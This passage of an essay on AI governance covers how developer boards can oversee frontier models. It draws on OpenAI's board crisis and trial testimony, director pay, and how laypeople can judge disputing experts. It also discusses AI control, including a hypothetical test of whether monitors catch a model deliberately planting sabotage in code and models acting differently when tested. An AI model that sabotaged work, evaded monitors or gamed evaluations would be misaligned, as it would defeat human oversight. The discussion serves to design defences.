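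For the fastest decisions, the board can authorize an employee to stop a training run or withdraw a model, but require its own approval for the work to restart. In November, OpenAI announced Control Room as a way to "track and stop AI workloads". Such software can make stopping quick, but somebody still needs the authority to use it. The directors must choose that person well and protect them after a false alarm that costs the company millions of dollars. They must also be able to meet soon after a stop. Hardly anyone would order one that had to last 45 days until the next board meeting, but many more people would if a committee could review it within days.

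### Limits on trading desks

Banks have faced a more extreme version of this problem for decades, because a trader can take a large position in seconds. The board or its risk committee approves an overall risk limit, and managers divide it among the trading desks. A risk department that does not report to the traders checks their positions every day. Suppose the board limits the estimated loss on a bad day to $100 million, and managers allocate $10 million of that to one desk. A trader on that desk can go up to the desk's limit without asking anyone. Above it, the trader has to sell or get permission from someone more senior, and serious breaches go to the board.

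This system lets part-time directors influence thousands of decisions they never see, but it depends on how people respond to breaches. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion in 2012 on complex credit trades. A US Senate subcommittee later found that the unit responsible had breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in four months, and that a new formula had roughly halved the unit's measured risk. The bank had plenty of timely figures, so the pace of trading was not the problem.

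An AI developer has no single measure of risk like a bank's estimated daily loss. A bank can also usually sell a position that has grown too large, though perhaps at a heavy loss, whereas nobody can recall a model that users have downloaded. But a board could limit things that are easier to count, such as how much computing power a training run may use before new tests, how many days staff may use a model before a full safety review, or how many agents may work without a person checking them. These limits would be crude, and a model could be dangerous while staying well within them. Staff would still know when to stop and ask, and a director with no technical background could understand a breach.

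### Speed and thin information

For most questions, the speed of model releases is probably a smaller obstacle to board oversight than poor information. Directors who met every week but read only management's summaries would receive the same incomplete account more often. At Silicon Valley Bank and Boeing, directors had enough opportunities to meet but lacked important facts.

Faster releases make poor information more dangerous because they leave less time for errors to come to light in other ways. Suppose a flaw in a developer's tests takes 60 days on average to surface, perhaps through an outside researcher or a worried employee, and has the same chance of surfacing on each day it remains hidden. If the next model comes out after 90 days, there is a 78% chance that someone will have found the flaw first. If it comes out after 16 days, the chance is only 23%, so the company will probably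 use the same flawed tests again.

In an emergency, the main obstacle to board oversight can be the time it takes directors to assemble. If a model is breaking into another company's systems at two in the morning, even perfectly informed directors would meet too late, so someone on duty has to be able to shut the model down without asking them.

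## OpenAI's unpaid nonprofit board: testimony about 2022 and 2023

Directors can also miss a decision because nobody tells them about it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Helen Toner, then one of its directors, has testified that the board learned of the launch from social media. She testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company and its leaders. The trial, in spring 2026, probably produced the fullest public record of how an AI developer's directors dealt with its managers, because former directors and executives had to answer questions under oath.

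### Who the directors were

At the end of 2022, a nonprofit with a nine-member board controlled all of OpenAI. Three members worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The six outsiders had other work. Toner was a researcher at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo ran the website Quora. Reid Hoffman was a venture capitalist, Will Hurd a former congressman, and Shivon Zilis an executive at Musk's company Neuralink.

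On paper, these directors had almost complete power. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 states that the charity "governs and oversees all activities" of the business through its board. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, and no shareholder could vote them out for doing so.

People usually call this board unpaid, and most of its outside directors were. According to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a collection of the charity's tax filings, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Hoffman received nothing in 2022, but related companies paid Zilis and Hurd $75,000 each. Zilis had received $200,000 in 2020. In 2023 none of the outside directors received anything. These figures exclude any equity pay (Fortune, 2024), so they don't rule out a director having a financial interest in the company.

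The 2022 filing lists three hours a week for each outside director, or 156 hours a year. This is about two-thirds of the average that Spencer Stuart found for directors of American public companies. McCauley, who was unpaid, had the longest hours of any outside director because the filing lists a further three for related organisations. The two paid outside directors are listed with no more hours than the others. These round numbers are presumably estimates.

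The charity had two employees. One, its secretary and treasurer, spent 30 hours of a 40-hour week on related organisations, and the other was a member of the technical staff. The directors therefore seem to have had nobody whose main job was to help them oversee the company. The charity had no whistleblower policy, though it planned to adopt one.

Executives also influenced who stayed on the board. Brockman testified that Zilis had not disclosed a relationship with Musk, with whom Zilis had children. Some directors wanted Zilis to leave, but Brockman and Altman persuaded them to let Zilis stay, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

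### What the directors did not know

Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch on social media and that she was "used to" the board not being informed about things (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She had given the same account of ChatGPT two years before the trial (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). Zilis supported it, testifying that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

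Management has a partial excuse, because OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, using a model from a series that customers already had, and few people at the company seem to have expected it to matter much. But the episode shows that when managers decide which releases are important enough for the board, they can make an honest mistake that directors have no chance to correct.

McCauley went further, saying that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed and that the directors came to have "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley described resistance to oversight, lies, and worries among senior staff. According to CryptoRank, McCauley also testified that Altman had lied to another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. If true, this would also have damaged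 the board, because directors who distrust one another are less likely to compare what management has told each of them.

### GPT-4 in India and the safety board

OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board was an internal committee that reviewed models before release. In one of two disputes involving the committee, Microsoft used an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the committee had reviewed it. When a former OpenAI employee described this to the New York Times in 2024, Microsoft at first denied it and then confirmed that it had run small tests. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the model itself posed no major risk but that the precedent was worrying, because a company needs safety procedures that people follow reliably. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the episode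 was one of the warning signs that led the board to dismiss Altman.

The second dispute was about whether a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed the committee's review. Futurism's *Under Oath* recounts testimony by Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that Altman had wrongly claimed OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip it. Sutskever put the complaint about Turbo in a 52-page memo for the outside directors. But in a sworn interview in October 2025, reproduced in part in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he did not know whether Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had been for or against it.

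Even a model that went through the committee might not have been reviewed thoroughly. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that Toner thought the committee's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Toner also compared making AI models to alchemy, because nobody had a clear-cut way to test whether they were safe. Directors who checked only that the committee had met would have learned little about the models.

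Murati complained mainly about Altman's management rather than about safety. According to Khaleej Times, Murati was concerned that Altman told different people opposite things, set executives against one another and created "chaos". Murati still wanted Altman to stay, and pressed the directors to explain the dismissal more fully. Management and safety are hard to separate completely, since a chief executive who misreports what the lawyers said about a safety review creates a problem for both.

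David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk about how nonprofit boards normally behave, also made a version of the argument for process oversight. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released Turbo without a review and had misled colleagues about it. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI, and Schizer answered that judging a board's responsibilities did not require knowledge of AI. Schizer estimated that he had so far earned $300,000 to $375,000 from the case at $1,500 an hour. That is 200 to 250 hours, well above the hours the 2022 filing lists for most of the outside directors for the whole year.

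### Altman's answers and the verdict

Altman denied trying to deceive the board. According to KTVU, he regretted "misunderstandings" and acknowledged a serious disagreement and a "breakdown of trust" with the directors. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

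OpenAI's new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's firing, and OpenAI announced the conclusions in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the previous directors fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because they worried about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct had not required dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence.

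Zico Kolter, who now chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified that OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety in Kolter's experience, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so this testimony provides little evidence about 2022 and 2023. John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, argued that the charity had gained from its business, turning $60 million into about $200 billion. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that the charity's directors knew much about what the business was doing.

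On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the legal deadline for his claims, which was two to three years. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk planned to appeal. Because the verdict concerned only the deadline, it did not settle whether Altman had misled the directors or whether they had overseen the company properly.

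### How far to trust the witnesses

Many of the witnesses had an interest in the outcome. Zilis worked for Musk. Murati and Sutskever each ran a competing AI company. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats after a decision that many people called a blunder, and would naturally want to justify it. Altman was defending his job and reputation. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee who testified for the company, had a stake in it worth more than $50 million.

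People's financial interests in the case were not always what one might expect. Fortune (2025) reported that a group of former employees, apparently including Campbell, had asked the court to consider their arguments. One of them, Todor Markov, held much of his savings in OpenAI shares and said he could lose a lot of money if Musk won.

The witnesses were also recalling events from several years earlier. Sutskever repeatedly could not remember who had asked for the memo, what they had said or what had happened in a conversation. He had taken most or all of the memo's screenshots from Murati and had never checked some of its claims with the people they concerned. Asked about relying on Murati's word, he said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo is still useful because he wrote it at the time, before anyone could know there would be a trial,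 but it is weak evidence for events he had only heard about.

The claim about ChatGPT is better supported than the broader claims about Altman's honesty, which depend more on which witness one believes. Toner and Zilis agree about ChatGPT despite having different interests, and OpenAI's witnesses do not seem to have produced any notice to the board that would contradict them. A single company with an unusual structure and an unusual chief executive cannot show how often part-time boards fail.

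### A vote the board could not enforce

By November 2023 Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had left the board, leaving six directors. Four votes were enough to dismiss Altman, the chief executive. D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever signed the decision on 16 November and announced it the next day. Former directors testified that they acted because of a pattern in Altman's behaviour related to honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, according to Bloomberg Government.

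They kept the plan from Altman. Sutskever had sent the memo only to the outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared that Altman would otherwise find a way to make their discussions "disappear". The secrecy made sense if the directors believed what they had heard about Altman, but it prevented them from consulting the people whose support they would need. Lopatto reports that when Altman heard the news, he warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos. They replied that it was too late to stop.

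The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and nobody seriously disputed that they had used it, but they had not secured the agreement of anyone else who mattered. McCauley testified that she had heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing the dismissal as an "evil coup". Field (2026) recounts in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that more than 750 employees, almost the whole company, signed a threat to resign and join Microsoft. The signatories included Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal.

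Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, had publicly offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Employees also had money at stake, because investors had been preparing to buy some of their shares at a very high valuation. Once colleagues had signed, each employee had a further reason to sign, because a job at OpenAI would not be worth much if everyone else left.

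Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and argued that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. A charity's director could defend that position in principle if the company was dangerous enough. But the staff would have taken their skills to Microsoft, where the charity had no power, so destroying OpenAI might not have made anyone safer. Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

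A board's threat to dismiss a chief executive is credible only if the company can survive the dismissal. Suppose directors think a new chief executive would improve matters by 10 if the staff stayed but make them worse by 30 if the staff left. Dismissal is then worthwhile only if the chance of a walkout is below 25%. At OpenAI a walkout turned out to be almost certain, and any later board or chief executive knows this.

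### Time, information, pay and power

The testimony only modestly supports the view that OpenAI's directors had too little time. Sutskever had not interacted often with Toner or McCauley, and saw McCauley at the offices about as often as the board met. A director who spent a day a week there might have heard about ChatGPT in conversation, but Altman could have told the whole board in a one-line email, which even a director with three hours a week would have read. Sutskever thought the dismissal was rushed, but blamed this on the board's inexperience "in board matters" rather than on its members' other commitments.

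The evidence for lack of information is much stronger. Toner, McCauley and Zilis all described a board that management did not keep informed, and because McCauley doubted Altman, more reports from the same source would not have helped. If Murati's evidence about the lawyers is right, even she, the full-time chief technology officer, received false information about a safety review. Outside directors would have had little chance of noticing this from the board papers.

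Lack of pay explains little here, since Zilis was receiving $75,000 in the year ChatGPT launched and learned no more about the launch beforehand than the unpaid directors did. The board's lack of its own staff probably mattered more. When the directors wanted evidence about Altman, they asked Sutskever, who already favoured dismissal, to collect screenshots, and he got them from Murati. An investigator working for the board could have asked OpenAI's lawyers directly what they had told Altman about the safety review. The directors would then have had either a much stronger case to put to OpenAI's employees or a reason to wait.

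The directors could not credibly threaten to remove Altman, which explains why the dismissal failed and may also help explain why they knew so little beforehand. A chief executive who does not expect to lose the job has less reason to volunteer bad news. This second explanation is conjecture, because Altman was apparently surprised by both the vote and the staff's support, and none of the witnesses could testify to what he had privately expected in 2022. Still, it suggests that giving directors more hours or money would have changed less than giving them their own sources of information and some allies inside the company.

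### What is known about volunteer boards

Most American nonprofits do not pay their directors. In a 2007 study for the Urban Institute, Francie Ostrower surveyed more than 5,000 nonprofits and found that 2% paid board members, rising to 10% among those that spent more than $40 million a year. About half of the respondents rated their boards as very active in financial oversight, but only 17% rated them as very active in monitoring the board's own performance. Because few boards pay, and those that do are often large and unusual, it is hard to tell from such surveys whether payment would make the others work harder.

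Evidence from listed companies suggests that paying directors might improve their attendance. *Do Directors Perform for Pay?* (Adams and Ferreira, 2008) found that directors were less likely to have poor attendance when meeting fees were higher, although the average fee was only about $1,000. Most of these directors were wealthy, so the fee may have worked partly by reminding them that the company expected them to attend. Better attendance also doesn't necessarily mean more effort, and the Israeli directors whom Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied were active at most meetings for very small fees.

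Pay can make directors work more but also make them less independent. A director who earns $140,000 a year and expects to serve another five years risks $700,000 by opposing a chief executive who might win. That loss might matter to a professor, though hardly to a billionaire. In the Chinese votes that Jiang and colleagues studied, companies were less likely to reappoint directors who dissented, which suggests that the risk is real. The three outside directors who voted to dismiss Altman were unpaid, so they had no fees to lose.

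Unpaid directors can have other reasons to keep their seats, such as prestige, contacts and access to an exciting company. Refusing to pay also favours the rich and people whose employers will lend their time. Payment has a small drawback under American law, because the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields a charity's volunteers from liability for ordinary negligence, but generally not if they receive more than $500 a year for their work. A fixed fee that management cannot change, for a term long enough to outlast one serious disagreement, would probably get more effort from directors without much loss of independence.

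### What OpenAI pays its directors now

OpenAI has since begun paying all its outside directors. The latest available figures are in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025. Outside directors who served the whole year received about $140,000 each. The filing lists their time as five hours a week, up from three in 2022. That is 260 hours a year, slightly more than the average director of an American public company reports, and the pay works out to about $540 an hour.

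The charity paid these directors nothing. All their pay came from related organisations, which are in effect the businesses they oversee. The charity controls those businesses, so Altman presumably could not cut a director's pay alone, but there would be less of a conflict of interest if the charity paid the directors directly. The filing lists eight of the nine board members as independent, but the tax form's definition of independence allows reasonable pay for serving as a director, so the count does not show whether the fees compromise their oversight.

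The form lists Kolter at five hours a week, the same as the other outside directors, even though he chairs the safety committee. Chairing it probably takes extra time, so whoever completed the form probably gave everyone the same number. The charity now has a whistleblower policy, but it reported only one employee in 2024. These figures predate the October 2025 restructuring, so the directors' pay and hours may have changed since.

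## How directors can decide when technical experts disagree

Even well-paid and well-informed directors will face technical disputes that they cannot settle themselves. Suppose the head of safety tells a board committee that a new model is safe enough to release, and an outside tester says it is not. Both have doctorates and have studied the same results. The directors cannot follow the whole argument, but they still have to decide whether to release the model.

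Anthropic had a mild version of this dispute in 2026 with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. As Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from one of Anthropic's own indicators that the factor was 1.97. In a private version of its report, Anthropic had accepted that the overall factor could plausibly be above 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

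A director needs no technical training to notice that the two sides agreed about the danger, nearly agreed about the number, and disagreed mainly about which side of a threshold it fell on. Finding out what a dispute is about is therefore a useful first step. Judging the underlying evidence would have been much harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were quite unsure about it.

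### What a layperson can go on

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a non-expert can reasonably choose between two experts. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests, and track records, and how many other experts agree with each.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a layperson, who usually can't tell whether a technical premise is true or supports the conclusion. But a director can see whether each side answers the other's objections. If the tester has a reply to every point and the head of safety leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence in the tester's favour. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers can come from practice in debating. Executives present to boards regularly and testers mostly do not, so directors would do better to compare written arguments.

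Experts, like testing teams, can share a blind spot, so the number of experts on each side can mislead a director. Suppose a director initially gives a model a 50% chance of being safe. If an expert who would approve 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones approves it, the director's estimate should rise to 75%. Approval from a second, equally accurate expert whose errors are unrelated to the first's should raise it to 90%. But if the second expert is as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the estimate should stay at 75%, and by Goldman's argument it should stay there even if twenty more such experts approve.

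AI safety is a small field, and many people in it have worked at the same few companies and use similar tests. METR began as a project of a research centre that Paul Christiano founded. If METR and Christiano both told OpenAI's safety committee that a model was dangerous, the second opinion would still be useful, but probably less useful than one from an expert with no ties to the first.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since established experts award them. They are weak evidence of expertise in AI risk because no profession examines and licenses people to judge whether a model is safe, as the accounting profession does for auditors. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can do research on models, which is only part of judging their safety.

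Experts' interests are easier for an outsider to check. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies funded by drug companies. Many of the people who know most about a frontier model work for its developer and own shares in the company. Outside testers often depend on developers for access, and researchers who warn of disaster may gain attention and grants. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what a layperson should do when every expert may be biased, and suspects that this is usually the case. Directors can allow for biases they know about, but will find it much harder to notice one that the whole field shares.

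Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a prediction that only an expert could make can become easy for anyone to check. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, but experts could make predictions that directors can check within weeks, such as whether outsiders will break a new safeguard in its first month.

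*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, argues for giving up on the problem as he framed it. That may be sensible for someone reading about a dispute at home. But unlike the juror in Goldman's example, who can't collect the witnesses' track records, a board can order a new test, hire a third expert, or make the company wait.

### When forecasters argued about AI risk

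Directors might hope that experts will agree if they argue for long enough. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, tested this in 2023 with 22 people who held opposed views on AI risk, and published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried half were all specialists. The sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events in areas such as politics and economics.

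The two groups discussed the question for eight weeks, but their views barely converged. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. The groups disagreed mostly about how the world works, so no single fact about AI was likely to resolve their disagreement.

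The institute has since checked some forecasts from a larger tournament it ran in 2022, which also included superforecasters and AI specialists. By mid-2025 it could score four questions about AI progress. The specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For example, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

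This complicates the case for relying on track records, because the superforecasters had some of the best in the world on other subjects but did worse than the specialists here. The institute also found no clear link between accuracy on these short-term questions and beliefs about extinction risk, so the results do not show which camp is right about that risk. A board that wants to use track records should collect them on questions similar to the ones it has to decide.

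The results are discouraging for any board that plans to wait for experts to agree. But directors have to decide whether a particular safeguard is good enough for a particular model, which rarely requires settling what will happen by 2100. Experts who disagree about the rest of the century may well agree on how to test that safeguard.

### When laypeople judged a debate

Other researchers have studied whether non-experts choose better after hearing both sides. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Khan and colleagues tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They asked people questions about long stories without letting them read the stories. Two AI models that could read the story argued for different answers,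 one right and one wrong.

In one study, human judges who heard AI models debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. They did worse with a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. Training the models to be more persuasive also made the debates more useful, presumably because it is easier to argue persuasively for the truth when an opponent can point out errors. In an earlier study with human debaters, published by Michael and colleagues in 2023, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser.

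Later work has been less uniformly positive. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with AI models as judges. Debate again beat a single adviser. It also clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but otherwise the results were mixed. Parrish and colleagues had found in 2022 that very short debates did not help human judges.

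A board resembles the case where debate helped, in that its experts know things the directors do not. But the debaters in Khan's study could quote the story, and software confirmed for the judge that the quotations were real. In a dispute about AI risk, the experts may disagree about what the evidence is, and both may be wrong. A head of safety is also unlikely to be wrong half the time, so directors would probably gain less from debate than the judges in these experiments did. The main lesson still seems sound. A board that hears only from management has a single adviser, whose confident mistakes are hard for a layperson to catch.

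### Why the law protects directors who choose wrongly

Under Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute, which Gesser and colleagues quote, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on officers, employees or outside experts. The company must have selected the expert with reasonable care, and the directors must reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence.

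In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a large severance payment at Disney, the Delaware Supreme Court listed six ways for shareholders to overcome the defence that directors relied on an expert. Shareholders can show, for example, that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert or that the company chose the expert carelessly, but the list does not include merely showing that the expert was wrong.

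Like the Caremark duty, this rule determines who should pay damages and gives directors little help in resolving a disagreement. The statute will probably protect them whether they follow the head of safety and the model causes harm, or follow the tester and lose a year's revenue over a false alarm. Directors therefore have a legal reason to choose qualified advisers, but little legal reason to work out which adviser is right.

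### Putting a specialist on the board

A director with technical training can judge experts in ways a layperson cannot. Goldman distinguishes the layperson's problem from that of scientists, who can compare other scientists' claims with their own knowledge. A specialist director could notice that two tests with reassuring results share a flaw, or that an alarming-sounding dispute makes no practical difference.

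OpenAI's safety committee has had two members with technical expertise, Kolter and Christiano, since September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation also made Christiano a non-voting observer on the business's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site run by OpenAI's critics, notes that OpenAI's agreement with California required a new director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and that the appointment came roughly six weeks before the deadline. It suggests that the appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. The timing may well have suited OpenAI, but that doesn't change Christiano's expertise.

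Christiano joined the committee because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and he wanted to contribute expertise at a critical time. He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable. He argued that AI may soon automate AI research and improve very rapidly, and that AI agents could undermine human control because developers train them to get as much reward as they can. He thought developers could help by improving safeguards, slowing down where necessary, and sharing evidence about risk.

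Christiano put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Together, these figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the following two years. He described them as subjective beliefs and not the output of a model.

The main difficulty with appointing a specialist is that the choice of specialist can largely determine the answer the board gets. The sceptics in the 2023 study put the chance of an existential catastrophe by the end of the century at 0.12%. The two questions are not quite the same, but a board that appointed one of those sceptics would get very different advice. The other directors are no better at judging a colleague's technical claims than anyone else's.

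Gesser and colleagues see further problems with putting an AI expert on the board. Few people have both deep AI expertise and the qualifications to be a good director, and many of those who qualify have investments or business ties in the industry. The other directors may also have less reason to learn about AI themselves.

A frontier developer probably still needs a specialist, but its board can reduce these problems.

 

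The board could appoint two specialists who disagree, as long as both are willing to explain their reasoning to the rest of the board. It could also ask the generalists to write down their views before the specialists speak. The generalists might still defer, but only after forming a view of their own.

### Outside reviewers at Anthropic

A developer can also bring in outside experts. Anthropic's policy on external reviewers excludes any organisation with a financial interest in the company, and any individual reviewer with a financial interest or a close personal relationship there. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose income and reputation do not depend entirely on AI developers. It consults the board on the choice of reviewers, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

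Reviewers see almost all of a Risk Report and say whether they disagree with its main claims, and why. They can publish criticism that contains no confidential information. Anthropic must commission a review if the Trust asks for one, or if a heavily redacted report covers models that have crossed the company's threshold for automating research.

Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and asks for their comments within 30 days. Directors could therefore wait 37 days for a second opinion on a decision that managers have already made. Anthropic hopes to move towards finishing the review before directors see the report, which would be much better. The policy also has no procedure for handling a reviewer's disagreement.

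### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its work from inside the company. In September, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell well short of that promise.

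The terms differ among the four. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of the company's own alignment tests. Transluce accepts no payment for the study, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides which requests for more access to grant. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

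Limited access to employees is a particular weakness. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. But an employee who wants to report a problem quietly may not want the company to arrange the meeting.

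The assessors have more freedom to publish than before. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Transluce now has editorial control of its report. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce can disclose whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

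Under Transluce's agreement, the safety committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so directors may read evidence that the public never sees. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee, or directly to the committee. These disputes are suitable for part-time directors to settle because someone who cannot judge an alignment test can still ask why an assessor needs a file and why managers want to withhold it.

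But this procedure covers only the conditions of the work. If Transluce concludes that an important test is worthless and OpenAI's researchers disagree, the published terms do not give the committee a method for deciding between them.

### A procedure for one dispute

A committee could agree on a method for handling expert disagreements before any arise. Suppose a developer wants to let a new model write much of its internal code. The head of safety believes the company's monitors would catch any sabotage, but an outside assessor disagrees. The committee asks each for a five-page written case, including the best argument against their own view and a result that would change their mind.

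The two papers show that both experts think the model is capable of sabotage but disagree about how often the monitors would catch it. So the committee asks a third party, chosen by neither side, to run a test in which a model deliberately plants 200 flaws in ordinary code. The head of safety predicts that the monitors will catch 95% of them, and the assessor predicts 75%. Before the test starts, the committee sets a pass mark of 90% and a deadline of 14 days. The company cannot use the model for this work in the meantime.

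The monitors catch 168 of the 200 flaws, or 84%. The margin of error is about five percentage points, so the true rate is probably below 90% and the model has to wait for better monitors. If the test had used only 20 flaws, the margin would have been about 16 points, and the same percentage would not have shown whether the true rate was below 90%. Directors should ask how many trials a test will include, which they can do without understanding code.

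The head of safety's prediction was 11 points too high, and the assessor's was nine points too low. If the committee records such predictions each time, it will gradually build the experts' track records on the kind of question it has to decide.

This procedure could fail if the experts misidentify the source of their disagreement, or if a model behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested. The directors also have to choose the pass mark, which depends on the stakes as well as the technology. If a model attempts sabotage 100 times a year, monitors that catch 90% of attempts will miss ten. Waiting is a sensible default because the company can end a delay at any time but may not be able to undo sabotage.

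Reading both papers would take a director about 20 minutes, so most of the cost comes from the delay. Suppose two weeks without the model cost the company $100 million, and one such test in twenty prevents a serious mistake. Twenty delays would cost $2 billion, so each mistake prevented would have to cost more than that to justify them. An epidemic or the theft of a very dangerous model could easily cost that much, but embarrassing chatbot behavior would not. The committee should therefore reserve the procedure for disputes about severe harm. If it used the procedure for twelve releases a year, one after another, the delays would total 24 weeks.

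A default to delay also gives power to anyone who can start a dispute. An assessor might object too readily, and managers might respond by hiring assessors who rarely object. The committee itself would have to decide whose objections can trigger a test, and vote on the deadline if the test is not ready. Careful developers would also be at a disadvantage, because a competitor with no such procedure could release a similar model during those two weeks.

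## Full-time directors, Board 3.0 and dedicated board staff

A committee that wants a third party to plant 200 flaws in a developer's code needs somebody to find that third party, write the contract, and check that managers hand over the right model. Most boards can only ask the company's own staff, who work for the managers. As early as 1972, Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, would serve on the board of the airline TWA only if he could hire staff to keep him informed, and TWA refused. The law professor Edward Rock told this story at a 2021 Columbia University conference on the ideas of Gilson and Gordon. Their Board 3.0 proposal would give some directors much of what Goldberg wanted.

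Reformers disagree about what part-time directors lack most. Some would give them more time, others better information or staff, and others stronger incentives to do the job well. A proposal that fixes one of these problems can leave the others unsolved, and at an AI developer it might make one of them worse.

### Directors who make a career of it

The simplest remedy for directors' lack of time is to make the role a full-time job. In *Reinventing the Outside Director* (1991), Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman proposed outside directors who would make a career of serving on a few boards. Gilson and Gordon later summarised the idea by saying that directors could be both very good and independent of management if the job was attractive and they depended on shareholders to keep it.

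A full-time director who works 2,000 hours a year and sits on five boards could give each board 400 hours, about 65% more than directors of American public companies report. Most of the statistical studies would still class this person as a busy director, but they ignore directors' other jobs, so they are weak evidence against full-time directors.

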